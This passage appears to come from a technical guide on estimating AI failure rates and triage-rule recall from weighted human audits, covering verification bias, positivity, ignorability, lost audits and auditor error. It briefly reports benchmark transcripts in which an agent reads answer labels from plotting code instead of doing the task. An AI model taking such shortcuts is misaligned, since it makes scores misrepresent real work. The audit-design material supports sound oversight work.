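| C, A | 1/6 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| C, B | 1/12 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Expected value | | 0.708 | 0.542 | 0.667 |

On average, the unweighted estimate is too high, the simple weights give one that is too low, and LURE gives the correct value, 2/3. LURE is still well off in most individual rows, as any estimate from two audits would be.

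*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights and mixes a small uniform component into every draw, so that every remaining output has some chance of being selected.

### The recall of the triage rule

The weights that correct the failure rate also correct any other count. We can use them to estimate, from the audits, how many cases in the whole population fall into each of the four combinations of flag and verdict.

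| | Audited failures | Audited non-failures | Weight | Estimated failures | Estimated non-failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 2 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Unflagged | 5 | 975 | 100 | 500 | 97,500 |

Without weights, the rule's recall appeared to be 300 out of 305, or 98.4%. The weighted counts give the correct recall, 600 out of 1,100, or 55%.

For good outputs, the raw counts err in the other direction. Of the 1,675 audited non-failures, 975 were unflagged, which would suggest that the rule leaves only 58% of good outputs unflagged. The weighted figure is 98.6%. Precision is the only measure that needs no correction in this design, because it concerns only flagged outputs, which all have the same weight. The raw count of 300 failures in 1,000 flagged outputs and the weighted count of 600 in 2,000 both give 30%.

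How far the raw recall goes wrong depends on the ratio of the two audit probabilities. For every failure the rule misses, it flags 600/490, or about 1.2. Auditing flagged outputs at 50 times the rate of the others multiplies this ratio by 50, to about 61 flagged failures for every unflagged one in the audits. In general,

$$\frac{\text{apparent recall}}{1-\text{apparent recall}} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}\times\frac{\text{true recall}}{1-\text{true recall}},$$

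with $p_1$ and $p_0$ again the audit probabilities of flagged and unflagged outputs. A rule with a true recall of only 10% would appear to catch 85% of failures under the example's audit plan.

The weighted recall depends heavily on the few failures found among unflagged outputs. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) studies filters that pass some items on and exclude the rest, and estimates their recall from separate random samples of the two pools. In the example, the unflagged outputs are the excluded pool, and the estimate of what the rule missed is based on five failures. If the reviewers had found three, the estimated recall would have been 67%, and with eight it would have been 43%. The paper also recommends fixing the split between the two samples before anyone looks at the verdicts.

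### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers meet the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. The test plays the part of the triage rule, and a biopsy or another definitive examination plays the part of the audit. Biopsies are costly and unpleasant, so doctors order them mostly for patients who test positive. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, use the name partial verification bias for the resulting error in the test's sensitivity, which is the medical term for recall. They also give the weighted formula, which they trace to work by Alonzo and Pepe that built on Horvitz and Thompson. With $F_i$ equal to 1 for a positive test, or a flagged output, it is

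$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_i F_i A_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_i A_i Y_i/p_i}.$$

An older correction, by Begg and Greenes, uses no explicit weights. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes it as completing the two-by-two table for the people whose disease status nobody verified. It assumes that among people with the same test result, those without a biopsy have the disease as often as those with one. In the example, 1,000 flagged outputs remain unaudited, and 30% of them would be failures, which adds 300 to the 300 already found. The 97,020 unaudited outputs that were not flagged would fail at the audited rate of 5 per 980, which adds 495 to the 5 already found. The completed table has 600 failures among flagged outputs and 500 among unflagged ones, the same as the weighted table.

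The two methods agree because they do the same arithmetic in a different order. Begg–Greenes multiplies the size of a group by the share of failures among its audits, and weighting multiplies the failures found by the size of the group divided by the number of its audits. The methods can give different estimates when the decision to audit depends on many variables, because Begg–Greenes then needs a model of how often each kind of output fails, while weighting needs a model of how often each kind gets audited. Here an AI operator has an advantage over a hospital, because software that picks outputs at random can record the audit probabilities. Doctors decide case by case who gets a biopsy, so researchers usually have to estimate the probabilities.

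*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) tested the corrections on simulated patients, whose true disease status was known. In one setting, 10% of 1,000 patients had the disease. The test detected 60% of them (its sensitivity) and cleared 90% of the healthy patients. Simulated doctors verified 80% of positive results and 40% of negative ones. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimates were as follows.

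| Method | Sensitivity (true value 0.600) | Share of healthy patients cleared (true value 0.900) |
|---|---|---|
| All patients verified | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Verified patients only, uncorrected | 0.749 | 0.819 |
| Begg–Greenes | 0.601 | 0.900 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.601 | 0.900 |

The formula for apparent recall predicts the uncorrected figure. Recall of 60% corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and doubling that gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Selection was mild in this simulation, where the verification probabilities differed by a factor of 2, compared with 50 in the AI example, but it still added 15 percentage points to apparent recall.

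In one simulated setting, with 200 patients, a disease rate of 10% and a true sensitivity of 90%, both corrected methods gave an average sensitivity of 0.83, while the uncorrected method gave 0.905. The corrected estimates were probably too low because the simulation discarded any data set with an empty cell in its two-by-two table. On average, only 0.8 verified patients per data set had the disease and a negative test, so nearly half of the data sets would have had none and been discarded. The remaining data sets had unusually many missed cases. An AI team could easily make the same mistake by reporting its triage rule's recall only in months when auditors found at least one missed failure.

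Corrections can be much larger in real data. Arifin and Yusof reanalysed a study of diaphanography, which looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy. Among those 88, the test seemed to catch 79% of cancers, but the weighted estimate was 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 55%. These figures imply that doctors verified positive results about nine times as often as negative ones. In a study of liver scans that verified the diagnosis for more than half of its 650 patients, the correction lowered the sensitivity only from 90% to 84%.

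Day and colleagues applied the Begg–Greenes correction to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men had complete results from an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. Doctors advised a biopsy for anyone with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because a computer program had spotted a lesion on his scan. The correction therefore estimates the cancer rate among the other 220 from one man who was not chosen at random, so the estimate can only be 0% or 100%. Sensitivity hardly changed after the correction, which suggests that his biopsy was clear, but one biopsy is weak evidence that the tests missed few cancers. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

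### The recall of transcript scanners

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues followed that advice with AI transcripts in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). An agentic benchmark gives an AI agent a series of tasks and scores whether it completes them, and a transcript records everything the agent did. They used two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to scan transcripts for four kinds of flaw in the benchmarks. In one task, for example, the agent was supposed to run a series of programs and read two labels off the resulting plot, but it found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs.

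The scanners gave each transcript a severity score from 0 to 3, and a score of at least 2 counted as a flag. Because real violations were rare, a simple random sample would have contained few of them. Mohl and colleagues therefore used stratified sampling. They divided the transcripts by benchmark and by whether they were flagged, and aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark. They weighted each graded transcript by the number of transcripts in its stratum divided by the number graded there, then calculated recall from the weighted totals of caught and missed violations.

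They also published the raw counts, so it is possible to see what the weights changed. These are the results for the GPT-5.4 scanner.

| Flaw in the benchmark | Violations confirmed by people | Of these, flagged | Unweighted recall | Weighted recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could get at the answer | 62 | 52 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) |
| The answer was easy to guess | 19 | 18 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) |
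| A tool was broken or missing | 10 | 9 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) |
| The required answer format was unclear | 20 | 14 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) |

The largest change is in the last row, where weighting lowered GPT-5.4's recall from 70% to 25%. This means the six missed violations carried, on average, about seven times the weight of the caught ones. Weighting also reversed the ranking of the two scanners on this flaw. GPT-5.4 caught 14 of the 20 violations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 12, but the weighted recall was 25% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Sonnet. The intervals overlap so much (Sonnet's runs from 27% to 70%) that neither ranking is secure.

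The intervals are wide even though people graded 742 transcripts in the test set, because the precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of confirmed violations. Mohl and colleagues had aimed for about 100 per flaw, enough by their calculation to estimate a recall of 85% to within 8.5 points either way. They found between 10 and 62, despite sampling flagged transcripts more heavily. If one transcript in ten contained a given flaw, a simple random sample would have needed about 1,000 graded transcripts to reach 100 violations, and far more for the rarer flaws.

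## Conditions on how the audits are chosen

The proof that weighted audits give the right failure rate on average depends on one cancellation. An output with audit probability $p_i$ enters the sum with that probability and carries the weight $1/p_i$, so on average it counts once. In practice, the real chance that a verdict on the output reaches the calculation may differ from the recorded $p_i$. If $p_i^*$ is the real chance, the expected value of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

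$$E[\hat\theta_{\mathrm{HT}}]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,p_i>0}\frac{p_i^*}{p_i}\,Y_i ,$$

so each failure counts $p_i^*/p_i$ times instead of once. The estimate can go wrong because some outputs had no chance of an audit, because reviewers chose audits for reasons that no log records, or because the logged probabilities are simply false.

### Outputs with no chance of an audit

Positivity is the condition that $p_i>0$ for every output in the population. If $p_i=0$, no weight can cancel it, because the output is never audited and so never enters the sum.

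A triage rule with a hard threshold violates positivity for most of the population. If the team audits only the 2,000 flagged outputs, every weight is 1. Horvitz–Thompson then gives 0.6% and Hájek gives 30%, the same two wrong answers the team could have gotten without weighting. The audits are compatible with any failure rate from 0.6%, if all 98,000 unflagged outputs are fine, to 98.6%, if they are all failures. The upper bound is implausible, but only because of information from outside the audits. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, trace such worst-case bounds to Charles Manski's work on selectively observed data.

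The distance between the bounds equals the share of the population that had no chance of an audit. When failures are rare, even a small share leaves the bounds far apart relative to the failure rate. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged outputs are in a language that none of the reviewers can read, and 25 of them are failures. The other 95,000 outputs contain 1,065 failures. Even if a team knew the 1,065 figure exactly, it could conclude only that the overall failure rate is between 1.07% and 6.07%.

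More audits elsewhere do not narrow the interval. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier for pictures of clothing that will also have to handle pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Under a stated limit on how much rotation can change the error rate, no number of labels on upright pictures alone brought the uncertainty within the target, but labelling some upright and some rotated pictures did.

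An average audit rate can hide the gap. At a 1% rate, the team should audit 50 of the 5,000 outputs. If the software selects 50 other outputs instead, the team still does 1,980 audits, for an average rate of 1.98%. Ao and colleagues therefore advise managers to keep a minimum audit rate within each segment, and to define the segments by facts known before the audit, such as the task type, the language or the customer's tier.

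Counting audits by segment is also the best way to notice the fault. The total of the weights should fall from 100,000 to about 95,000, but if the software decides on each output separately, the total has a standard deviation of about 3,000, so the shortfall could be due to chance. If 5,000 outputs each had a 1% chance of being audited, the probability that none would be audited is about one in $10^{22}$. A segment of 50 outputs would get no audit in 60% of weeks at the same rate, but this doesn't violate any condition because each output still had a 1% chance.

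The remedy is an audit floor, a smallest audit probability that applies to every output. Applying it output by output, with a random draw, protects every segment, including those that nobody thought to define. In the foreign-language segment, 50 audits would probably find no failures. Statisticians have a rule of three for this case: after $n$ random audits without a failure, $3/n$ is roughly a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For 50 audits the limit is 6%, or 300 of the 5,000 outputs. The segment then adds at most about 0.3 percentage points of uncertainty instead of 5. (A very low floor makes the weights large and the estimate noisy.)

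Teams can accidentally remove the floor on audit probability when they use past results to guide future audits. A formula that assigns audits in proportion to the failures found so far would assign none to a segment where 50 audits found no failures. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which plans human checks of AI-assigned labels, replaces the zero with the rule-of-three limit so that the formula doesn't deny audits to "exactly the strata whose error rate is unknown".

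Some outputs cannot be given a minimum probability of being audited. OpenAI's search for unknown kinds of misalignment covered only users whose settings allowed it, and a company cannot audit conversations that it has promised not to read. Ao and colleagues formally require positivity only for cases that are "eligible for auditing", which simplifies the mathematics but makes the ineligible cases easy to forget. An honest report either limits its stated population to outputs that the company may read or gives the wider interval for all outputs.

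De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose another way to fill the gap, which is to accept experts' implied judgement as the true label for kinds of cases they almost never choose. They tested this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which cases to investigate. If a model predicted less than a 5% chance of investigation, they recorded the case as one in which no child would need to leave home. This might be sensible for training a model to rank cases by risk, but using it to estimate a failure rate assumes that the cases experts almost never choose contain no failures, which is part of what the estimate should measure. The triage rule in the example is correct for 99.5% of the outputs it leaves unflagged, yet accepting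 its judgement would miss 45% of the failures.

### When reviewers choose what to audit

Positivity is not enough if the choice of audits depends on what the auditor would find. Ignorability is the condition that, once we know what the system recorded about an output beforehand, its verdict makes no further difference to its chance of an audit:

$$P(A_i=1\mid X_i,Y_i)=P(A_i=1\mid X_i)=p_i ,$$

where $X_i$ stands for the recorded information. The proof uses this when it replaces $A_i$ by $p_i$ for failures and non-failures alike.

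Suppose the software still draws the 1,000 flagged audits, but reviewers choose the 980 unflagged ones. The log records an audit probability of 0.01 for each unflagged output, since 980 is 1% of 98,000. A reviewer who skims the first lines of outputs and opens the ones that seem odd will find more failures than a random draw would. A reviewer trying to meet a quota will open short, simple outputs and probably find fewer.

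| A failure's chance of being opened, compared with another unflagged output | Failures expected in 980 audits | Estimated failure rate | Estimated recall of the triage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 9.8 | 1.58% | 38% |
| The same | 4.9 | 1.09% | 55% |
| Half as high | 2.5 | 0.85% | 71% |

In all three rows, the weights add up to exactly 100,000, and every segment could have its proper share of audits. The problem is how reviewers choose among outputs that look identical in the log, so checking the log cannot reveal it.

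Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their example, bail, we learn whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases him, and the judge's decision may depend on things in the courtroom that no database records. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem from his work advising a company on small loans. He could see whether applicants had repaid if the loan officers had accepted them and a new algorithm would have refused them, but he could learn nothing about those the officers had refused and the algorithm would have accepted. He calls the unrecorded influences on such decisions "intangibles".

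Doctors, too, can order a test because of something that nobody records, such as how much pain a patient is visibly in (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024, *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*). Tested and untested patients with identical records may then differ in their risk of disease.

Choosing audits by random draw ensures ignorability. The suspicion score can be used to set the audit probability $p_i$, but once $p_i$ is set, only chance determines whether the output is audited. The score does not have to be accurate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* reports tests with automated judges that were biased, that made nearly the same errors as one another, or that all misread the same 8% or so of cases. The conclusions stayed valid in each test because they relied on random audits, not on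 the judges' accuracy.

Ao and colleagues argue that their set-up satisfies ignorability because the decision to audit comes before any human review. That holds when software makes the decision. But a reviewer who glances at an output to decide whether it deserves an audit has already begun the review. If she skips the dull ones without recording a verdict, she adds a second triage rule with unknown probabilities. Reviewers therefore need to record a verdict on every output that the software draws, even those that look dull.

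### How far checks can detect selection on the verdict

Some checks can detect part of the problem. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) compares audited and unaudited cases on an error-prone measure that exists for all of them. An AI team could make the same comparison using the suspicion score. Suppose a tenth of the unflagged outputs, 9,800, scored just below the threshold. If reviewers had chosen 980 unflagged outputs at random, about 98 would have come from this group. They chose 150, which suggests their selection was not random.

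Boeschoten and colleagues measure such a mismatch with a statistic called the deviance. For each combination of score group and audit status, it compares the actual count $n$ with the count $\hat n$ expected if selection ignored the score:

$$D = 2\sum n\,\log\frac{n}{\hat n}.$$

Here $D$ is about 27. If the reviewers had picked outputs at random, $D$ would average about 1 and exceed 3.8 only one time in twenty, so they clearly favoured suspicious outputs. The team can correct for that preference by weighting the two score groups separately.

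A small deviance proves much less, because two outputs with the same score can still look different to a reviewer. If she picks the worse one, comparing the scores will not show it. Boeschoten and colleagues have to assume that selection and verdict are not directly linked after accounting for the recorded variables. They note that auditors can ensure this by drawing the sample themselves, but if someone else chose the audits, it may depend on whether the right variables were recorded.

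The team could detect the problem from the verdicts if it also audited a random sample, but this would take many audits. With 980 hand-picked and 980 random audits of unflagged outputs, the expected numbers of failures are 9.8 and 4.9. The standard error of the difference is nearly 4, so the team could easily miss a bias that raises its estimate by almost half. A random sample large enough to check the hand-picked audits would also be large enough to produce the estimate without them.

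### Keeping user reports and reviewers' nominations

A team that selects audits at random can still act on user reports of harmful answers and on reviewers' hunches. It can put those outputs in a separate stratum and audit all of them, which gives each one an audit probability of 1 and a weight of 1.

Suppose users and reviewers nominate 200 unflagged outputs, of which 60 are failures. The other 97,800 contain 430. The team audits all 200 and a random 1% of the rest, and expects to find 4.3 failures in the random part. The weighted count is

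$$300\times 2 + 60\times 1 + 4.3\times 100 = 1{,}090,$$

which is the true number. It does not matter why anyone nominated an output or how good the nominations were. Without the separate stratum, a clerk who gave the 60 nominated failures the usual unflagged weight of 100 would turn them into 6,000 and put the failure rate at about 7%.

Nominations must not depend on the result of the random audit, though. If a reviewer finds a failure in the random part and then nominates it, the output must keep its weight of 100 and not move to the nominated stratum, where its weight would be 1. If reviewers moved every failure they found this way, the estimate would fall to 0.66% and leave out most of the failures that the triage rule missed. A user's report can safely arrive after the draw if the user did not know about the audit and the team audits every reported output.

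The same method can correct for audits that reviewers have already chosen themselves. In the case where they favoured failures, the 980 hand-picked audits contain 9.8 failures on average, and the remaining 97,020 unflagged outputs contain about 480. The team can count each hand-picked audit once, then audit a random 1% of the remainder and weight each of those by 100. The estimate is then unbiased, however the reviewers made their choices, but the first 980 audits provide information only about the outputs they covered.

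Boeschoten and colleagues reuse old audits by adding new cases and dropping some old ones, within limits the auditor sets, until the audited cases resemble the population on the recorded variables. This can save a lot of work where auditing is expensive, but the result depends on the assumption that the recorded variables explain how the earlier cases were chosen.

### When the logged probabilities are wrong

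Even when outputs are drawn at random, the logged probability $p_i$ must equal $p_i^*$, the actual probability that output $i$ is drawn and its verdict recorded. If software draws an output with probability 0.01 but half of the drawn outputs never get a verdict, the actual probability is 0.005.

Suppose the export from the review tool silently drops a random half of the unflagged audits. The team then has 490 of them, with 2.45 failures on average. It still gives each a weight of 100, so it estimates 245 failures among the unflagged outputs instead of 490. Horvitz–Thompson gives (600 + 245)/100,000, or 0.85%, which is too low because half of the unflagged failures are missing from the numerator. Hájek has the same numerator but divides by the sum of the weights, which is now 2,000 + 49,000 = 51,000. It gives 1.66%, which is too high because the denominator has also lost 49,000 mostly good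 outputs.

This fault is easy to notice because the weights should add up to about 100,000, and a total of 51,000 is about 16 standard deviations too low. Adding them up separately for flagged and unflagged outputs shows where the loss occurred. A large gap between the two estimates is another warning, since in the example they differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point when the weights are correct.

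The weights can add up to the right total even when some logged probabilities are wrong. Suppose the software draws from an outdated version of the suspicion score, so that half of the unflagged outputs have a real audit probability of 0.015 and the other half 0.005, while the log records 0.01 for all of them. The weights still add up to 100,000 on average. If all 490 unflagged failures are in the first half, each counts 1.5 times on average, and the estimate averages 1.34%. Comparing weighted totals with known totals for many recorded features would probably expose the error. For example, the logs give the number of long conversations, and the weights of the audited long conversations should add up to about that number.

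The best way to fix lost audits is to recover them. If that is impossible and the loss was random, using the actual probability of 0.005 and a weight of 200 returns the expected estimate to 1.09%. But reviewers often abandon audits because the case is difficult, and the AI may fail more often on difficult cases. If they abandoned half of the good outputs but three quarters of the failures, weights of 200 would bring the total weight back to almost 100,000 but leave the estimate at 0.85%. Late verdicts cause a similar problem until they arrive.

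Ao and colleagues tell managers to log each output's audit probability, whether or not the output is audited, and to track changes to the audit policy. This takes almost no effort if done when the software randomly decides whether to audit an output.

### Simulations with known probabilities

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested weighting on medical prediction models, for which the true outcome is often missing. In their first set of simulations, a model whose true accuracy and precision were both 0.75 predicted a yes-or-no label for each of 10,000 artificial patients. They hid some of the true labels in five ways and measured the model's performance from the rest.

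| Labels more likely to remain | Accuracy, unweighted | Accuracy, weighted | Precision, unweighted | Precision, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a random half) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cases hard to predict | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Cases easy to predict | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Negative labels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Positive labels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

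Weighting recovered the truth in all five scenarios, even the last two, where selection depended on the label itself, violating ignorability. It worked because the simulation supplied the exact selection probability for each label, which in the last row was 1 for positives and 0.5 for negatives. An audit team could do the same if it knew that its reviewers were exactly twice as likely to open a failure, but in practice nobody knows that ratio. With it, the team would weight the 9.8 failures found by about 50 instead of 100 and get the correct 490.

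The second set of simulations used real records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics. Corbin and colleagues trained three models to predict the results of common laboratory tests, so that doctors could get an alert when a test was unnecessary. If a doctor follows the alert and cancels the test, nobody learns whether the model was right. The remaining tests are the ones whose results were harder for the model to predict. As a result, the models' measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was up to 20% too low. A hospital relying on that measurement might have withdrawn a useful tool.

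Corbin and colleagues proposed withholding a random 5% of the alerts and giving the results from those cases a weight of 20, which amounts to an audit floor. The weighted AUROC matched the true one at every alert threshold they tried, though the estimates became noisier when they withheld fewer alerts.

No simulation used wrong probabilities, so the experiments do not measure how quickly weighting deteriorates as the probabilities become less accurate. Corbin and colleagues preferred to randomise because they expected weighting to fail if a hospital let every alert through and estimated the probability that doctors would ignore each one. They reasoned that doctors probably respond to things about the patient that the record omits, which would make the estimated probabilities wrong.

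### Estimating probabilities that nobody logged

If the audits are already done and no one recorded each output's probability of being audited, the team can estimate those probabilities from the recorded features of all outputs, audited or not. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that no labels are missing when predicting which cases people choose, because every case has a record of whether they chose it.

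Suppose reviewers preferred short outputs. The 98,000 unflagged outputs consist of 78,400 short ones with 98 failures and 19,600 long ones with 392 failures. The reviewers opened 931 short outputs and 49 long ones. We assume that, among outputs of similar length, their choice did not depend on the verdict.

| | Outputs | Audits | Estimated probability | Weight | Failures expected in audits | Weighted failures |
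|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 78,400 | 931 | 0.0119 | 84 | 1.16 | 98 |
| Long | 19,600 | 49 | 0.0025 | 400 | 0.98 | 392 |

If every unflagged audit had a weight of 100, the estimated failure rate would be 0.81%. Estimating the audit probability separately for each output length gives 1.09%. With many features, the team would fit a statistical model, such as a logistic regression, instead of using a simple table. Estimated probabilities close to zero may mean that some kinds of output had no real chance of an audit. Even in this simple example, the estimate for long outputs depends on about one failure.

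Estimated audit probabilities cannot correct for anything the record omits. In the earlier case where reviewers were twice as likely to open a failure, the estimated probability for an unflagged output is 980/98,000, or 0.01, and the estimated failure rate is again 1.58%.

The team can also fit an outcome model, which predicts from the recorded features how likely an output is to be a failure. If $m(X_i)$ is this prediction and $\hat p(X_i)$ the estimated audit probability, the two combine as

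$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m(X_i)+\frac{A_i\,\bigl(Y_i-m(X_i)\bigr)}{\hat p(X_i)}\right].$$

The first term predicts a verdict for every output, and the second uses the audits to correct the predictions. For outputs with the same recorded features, let $r$ be the true failure rate and $p^*$ the real audit probability. If selection is ignorable, the average error for these outputs is

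$$m+\frac{p^*}{\hat p}\,(r-m)-r=\left(1-\frac{p^*}{\hat p}\right)(m-r).$$

The estimate's error depends on the product of the errors in the model of the audits and the model of the verdicts, so the estimate is right in large samples if either model is right. Statisticians call this double robustness.

The silently dropped audits show how much this helps. The unflagged outputs had a real audit probability of 0.005 and a failure rate of 0.5%. The flagged outputs contribute 600 failures in every row.

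| Assumed audit probability | Predicted failure rate of unflagged outputs | Estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (wrong) | 0.5% (right) | 1.09% |
| 0.005 (right) | 0.3% (wrong) | 1.09% |
| 0.01 (wrong) | 0.3% (wrong) | 0.99% |
| 0.01 (wrong) | 5% (very wrong) | 3.30% |

When both models are slightly wrong, the result can still be better than the 0.85% from weighting alone. But if the outcome model is very bad and the probabilities are also wrong, the result is far worse.

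Double robustness does not protect against selection that depends on unrecorded information. Reviewers who were twice as likely to open a failure as a non-failure found failures in 1% of the unflagged outputs they audited, so an outcome model fitted to those audits predicts 1% for the rest. The outcome and propensity models both fit the records perfectly, and combining them gives an estimated failure rate of 1.58%. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, found the same weakness in methods that combine a few true labels with many machine predictions. When they tested housing data in which the chance of a label depended on the missing value, every method they tried was biased, including the plain analysis of labelled cases. They regard the assumption that labelled and unlabelled cases are comparable as largely untestable and advise researchers to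 justify it by study design and outside knowledge.

### Reporting a range when selection is in doubt

A team that cannot defend ignorability can show how much its estimate depends on that assumption. Rambachan and colleagues do this by limiting how much unaudited cases may differ from audited ones. Let $\Gamma$ be the failure rate of the unaudited outputs divided by that of the audited outputs with the same recorded features. Ignorability implies $\Gamma=1$, while the worst-case bounds require only that failure rates lie between 0 and 100%.

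Suppose reviewers chose which 980 unflagged outputs to audit and found 10 failures. If the 97,020 unread unflagged outputs failed at the same rate, they would contain 990 failures. Adding the 10 found and the 600 estimated from random audits of flagged outputs gives 1,600 failures, or 1.60% of all outputs. If the unread unflagged outputs instead failed at $\Gamma$ times the audited rate, they would contain $990\Gamma$ failures.

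| Failure rate of unread outputs, compared with hand-picked ones | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.60% |
| Between half and double | 1.11% to 2.59% |
| Between a third and triple | 0.94% to 3.58% |
| No limit | 0.61% to 97.6% |

The true rate in the example is 1.09%, just outside the range from half to double. The ranges also leave out sampling error, which is considerable with 10 failures.

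A team may care less about the range than about whether a particular claim holds. If it has promised a failure rate below 2%, the unread outputs can contain at most 1,390 failures, so the claim holds as long as $\Gamma$ is below 1.4. Rambachan and colleagues call this threshold a breakdown level. In their study of personal loans at a large Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how much applicants without a loan would have to differ from those with one, given the same records, for that gap to disappear. Readers could then judge whether a difference that large was plausible.

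The marginal sensitivity model limits the selection instead of the outcome. It assumes that unrecorded variables multiply or divide the odds of selection by at most a chosen number. If reviewers were between half and twice as likely to open a failure as another unflagged output, the 10 failures they found represent about 500 to 2,000 failures, and the overall failure rate is between 1.1% and 2.6%. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to cases where the part of the selection probability that depends on recorded variables is estimated.

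Rambachan and colleagues consider limits on selection hard to reason about when judges or doctors made the choices in the past. An audit team is in a better position because it can experiment on its reviewers by adding known failures to the queue and counting how often they open them. This works only if the planted failures resemble the natural ones.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range much further. Balachandar and colleagues studied 54,746 younger women in a British health database. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. Based on the records alone, the cancer rate among the untested women could have been anything. Based on national statistics, the rate for the whole group was probably about 2%, which implies roughly 1% for the untested women. An AI team seldom has such a figure, since the overall rate is what it is trying to estimate.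 An earlier random audit could supply one, provided that neither the system nor its users had changed much since.

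## Errors in the human verdict

The calculations so far have assumed that every verdict is right, but auditors make mistakes. Weighting corrects for which outputs people audited. It doesn't correct wrong verdicts, and it multiplies them by the same weights it would apply if they were right.

Suppose the auditors in the example recognise every failure but wrongly fail 0.5% of the sound outputs among the unflagged ones. The 980 unflagged audits contain about 975 sound outputs, so the auditors wrongly fail about five. Each has a weight of 100, and together they add about 488 failures that don't exist. The estimated failure rate rises from 1.09% to 1.58%, and the triage rule's estimated recall falls from 55% to 38%. The same error rate on flagged outputs would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, because it would produce only three or four wrong verdicts, each with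 a weight of 2.

When failures are this rare, an auditor who misjudges even one sound output in 200 is not accurate enough, though most managers would be happy with that error rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $r$ the auditors' sensitivity (the share of failures they recognise) and $f$ their false-positive rate (the share of sound outputs they wrongly fail). Recognised failures make up $r\theta$ of all outputs and wrongly failed ones make up $f(1-\theta)$, so the weighted audits estimate

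$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (r-f)\,\theta .$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) because the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. It works only if $r$ is greater than $f$, meaning that auditors fail bad outputs more often than sound ones. If $f$ is 0.5% for all outputs in the example and $r$ is 1, then $m$ is 1.585%, and the correction gives (0.01585 − 0.005)/0.995, or 1.09%.

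Dobi and colleagues use the same formula at Pinterest, where a language model supplies most of the verdicts. The algebra doesn't depend on who makes the errors. Dividing the error by the true rate shows why they watch false positives so closely:

$$\frac{m-\theta}{\theta} = \frac{f}{\theta} - (1-r+f).$$

Missing a tenth of all failures lowers the estimate by a tenth, however common failures are, but the term $f/\theta$ grows without limit as failures become rarer. The following results use $r$ = 90% and $f$ = 0.5%.

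| True failure rate | Measured rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.45% | −5.5% |
| 1.09% | 1.48% | +35% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% | +490% |

False alarms and missed failures cancel out when the true failure rate is about 4.8%. Below that rate, the auditors overstate the failure rate even though they miss one failure in ten.

Dobi and colleagues don't always apply the correction. Their rule of thumb is to start once $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or once the gap between model and human verdicts approaches the smallest change they want to detect. In the example, a tenth of the measured rate is about 0.16%, so an $f$ of 0.5% clearly calls for correction. When $f$ is much smaller, correcting may do more harm than good, because $r$ and $f$ are themselves estimates. If the estimates are independent, the variance is approximately

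$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat m)+\hat\theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}{(\hat r-\hat f)^2}.$$

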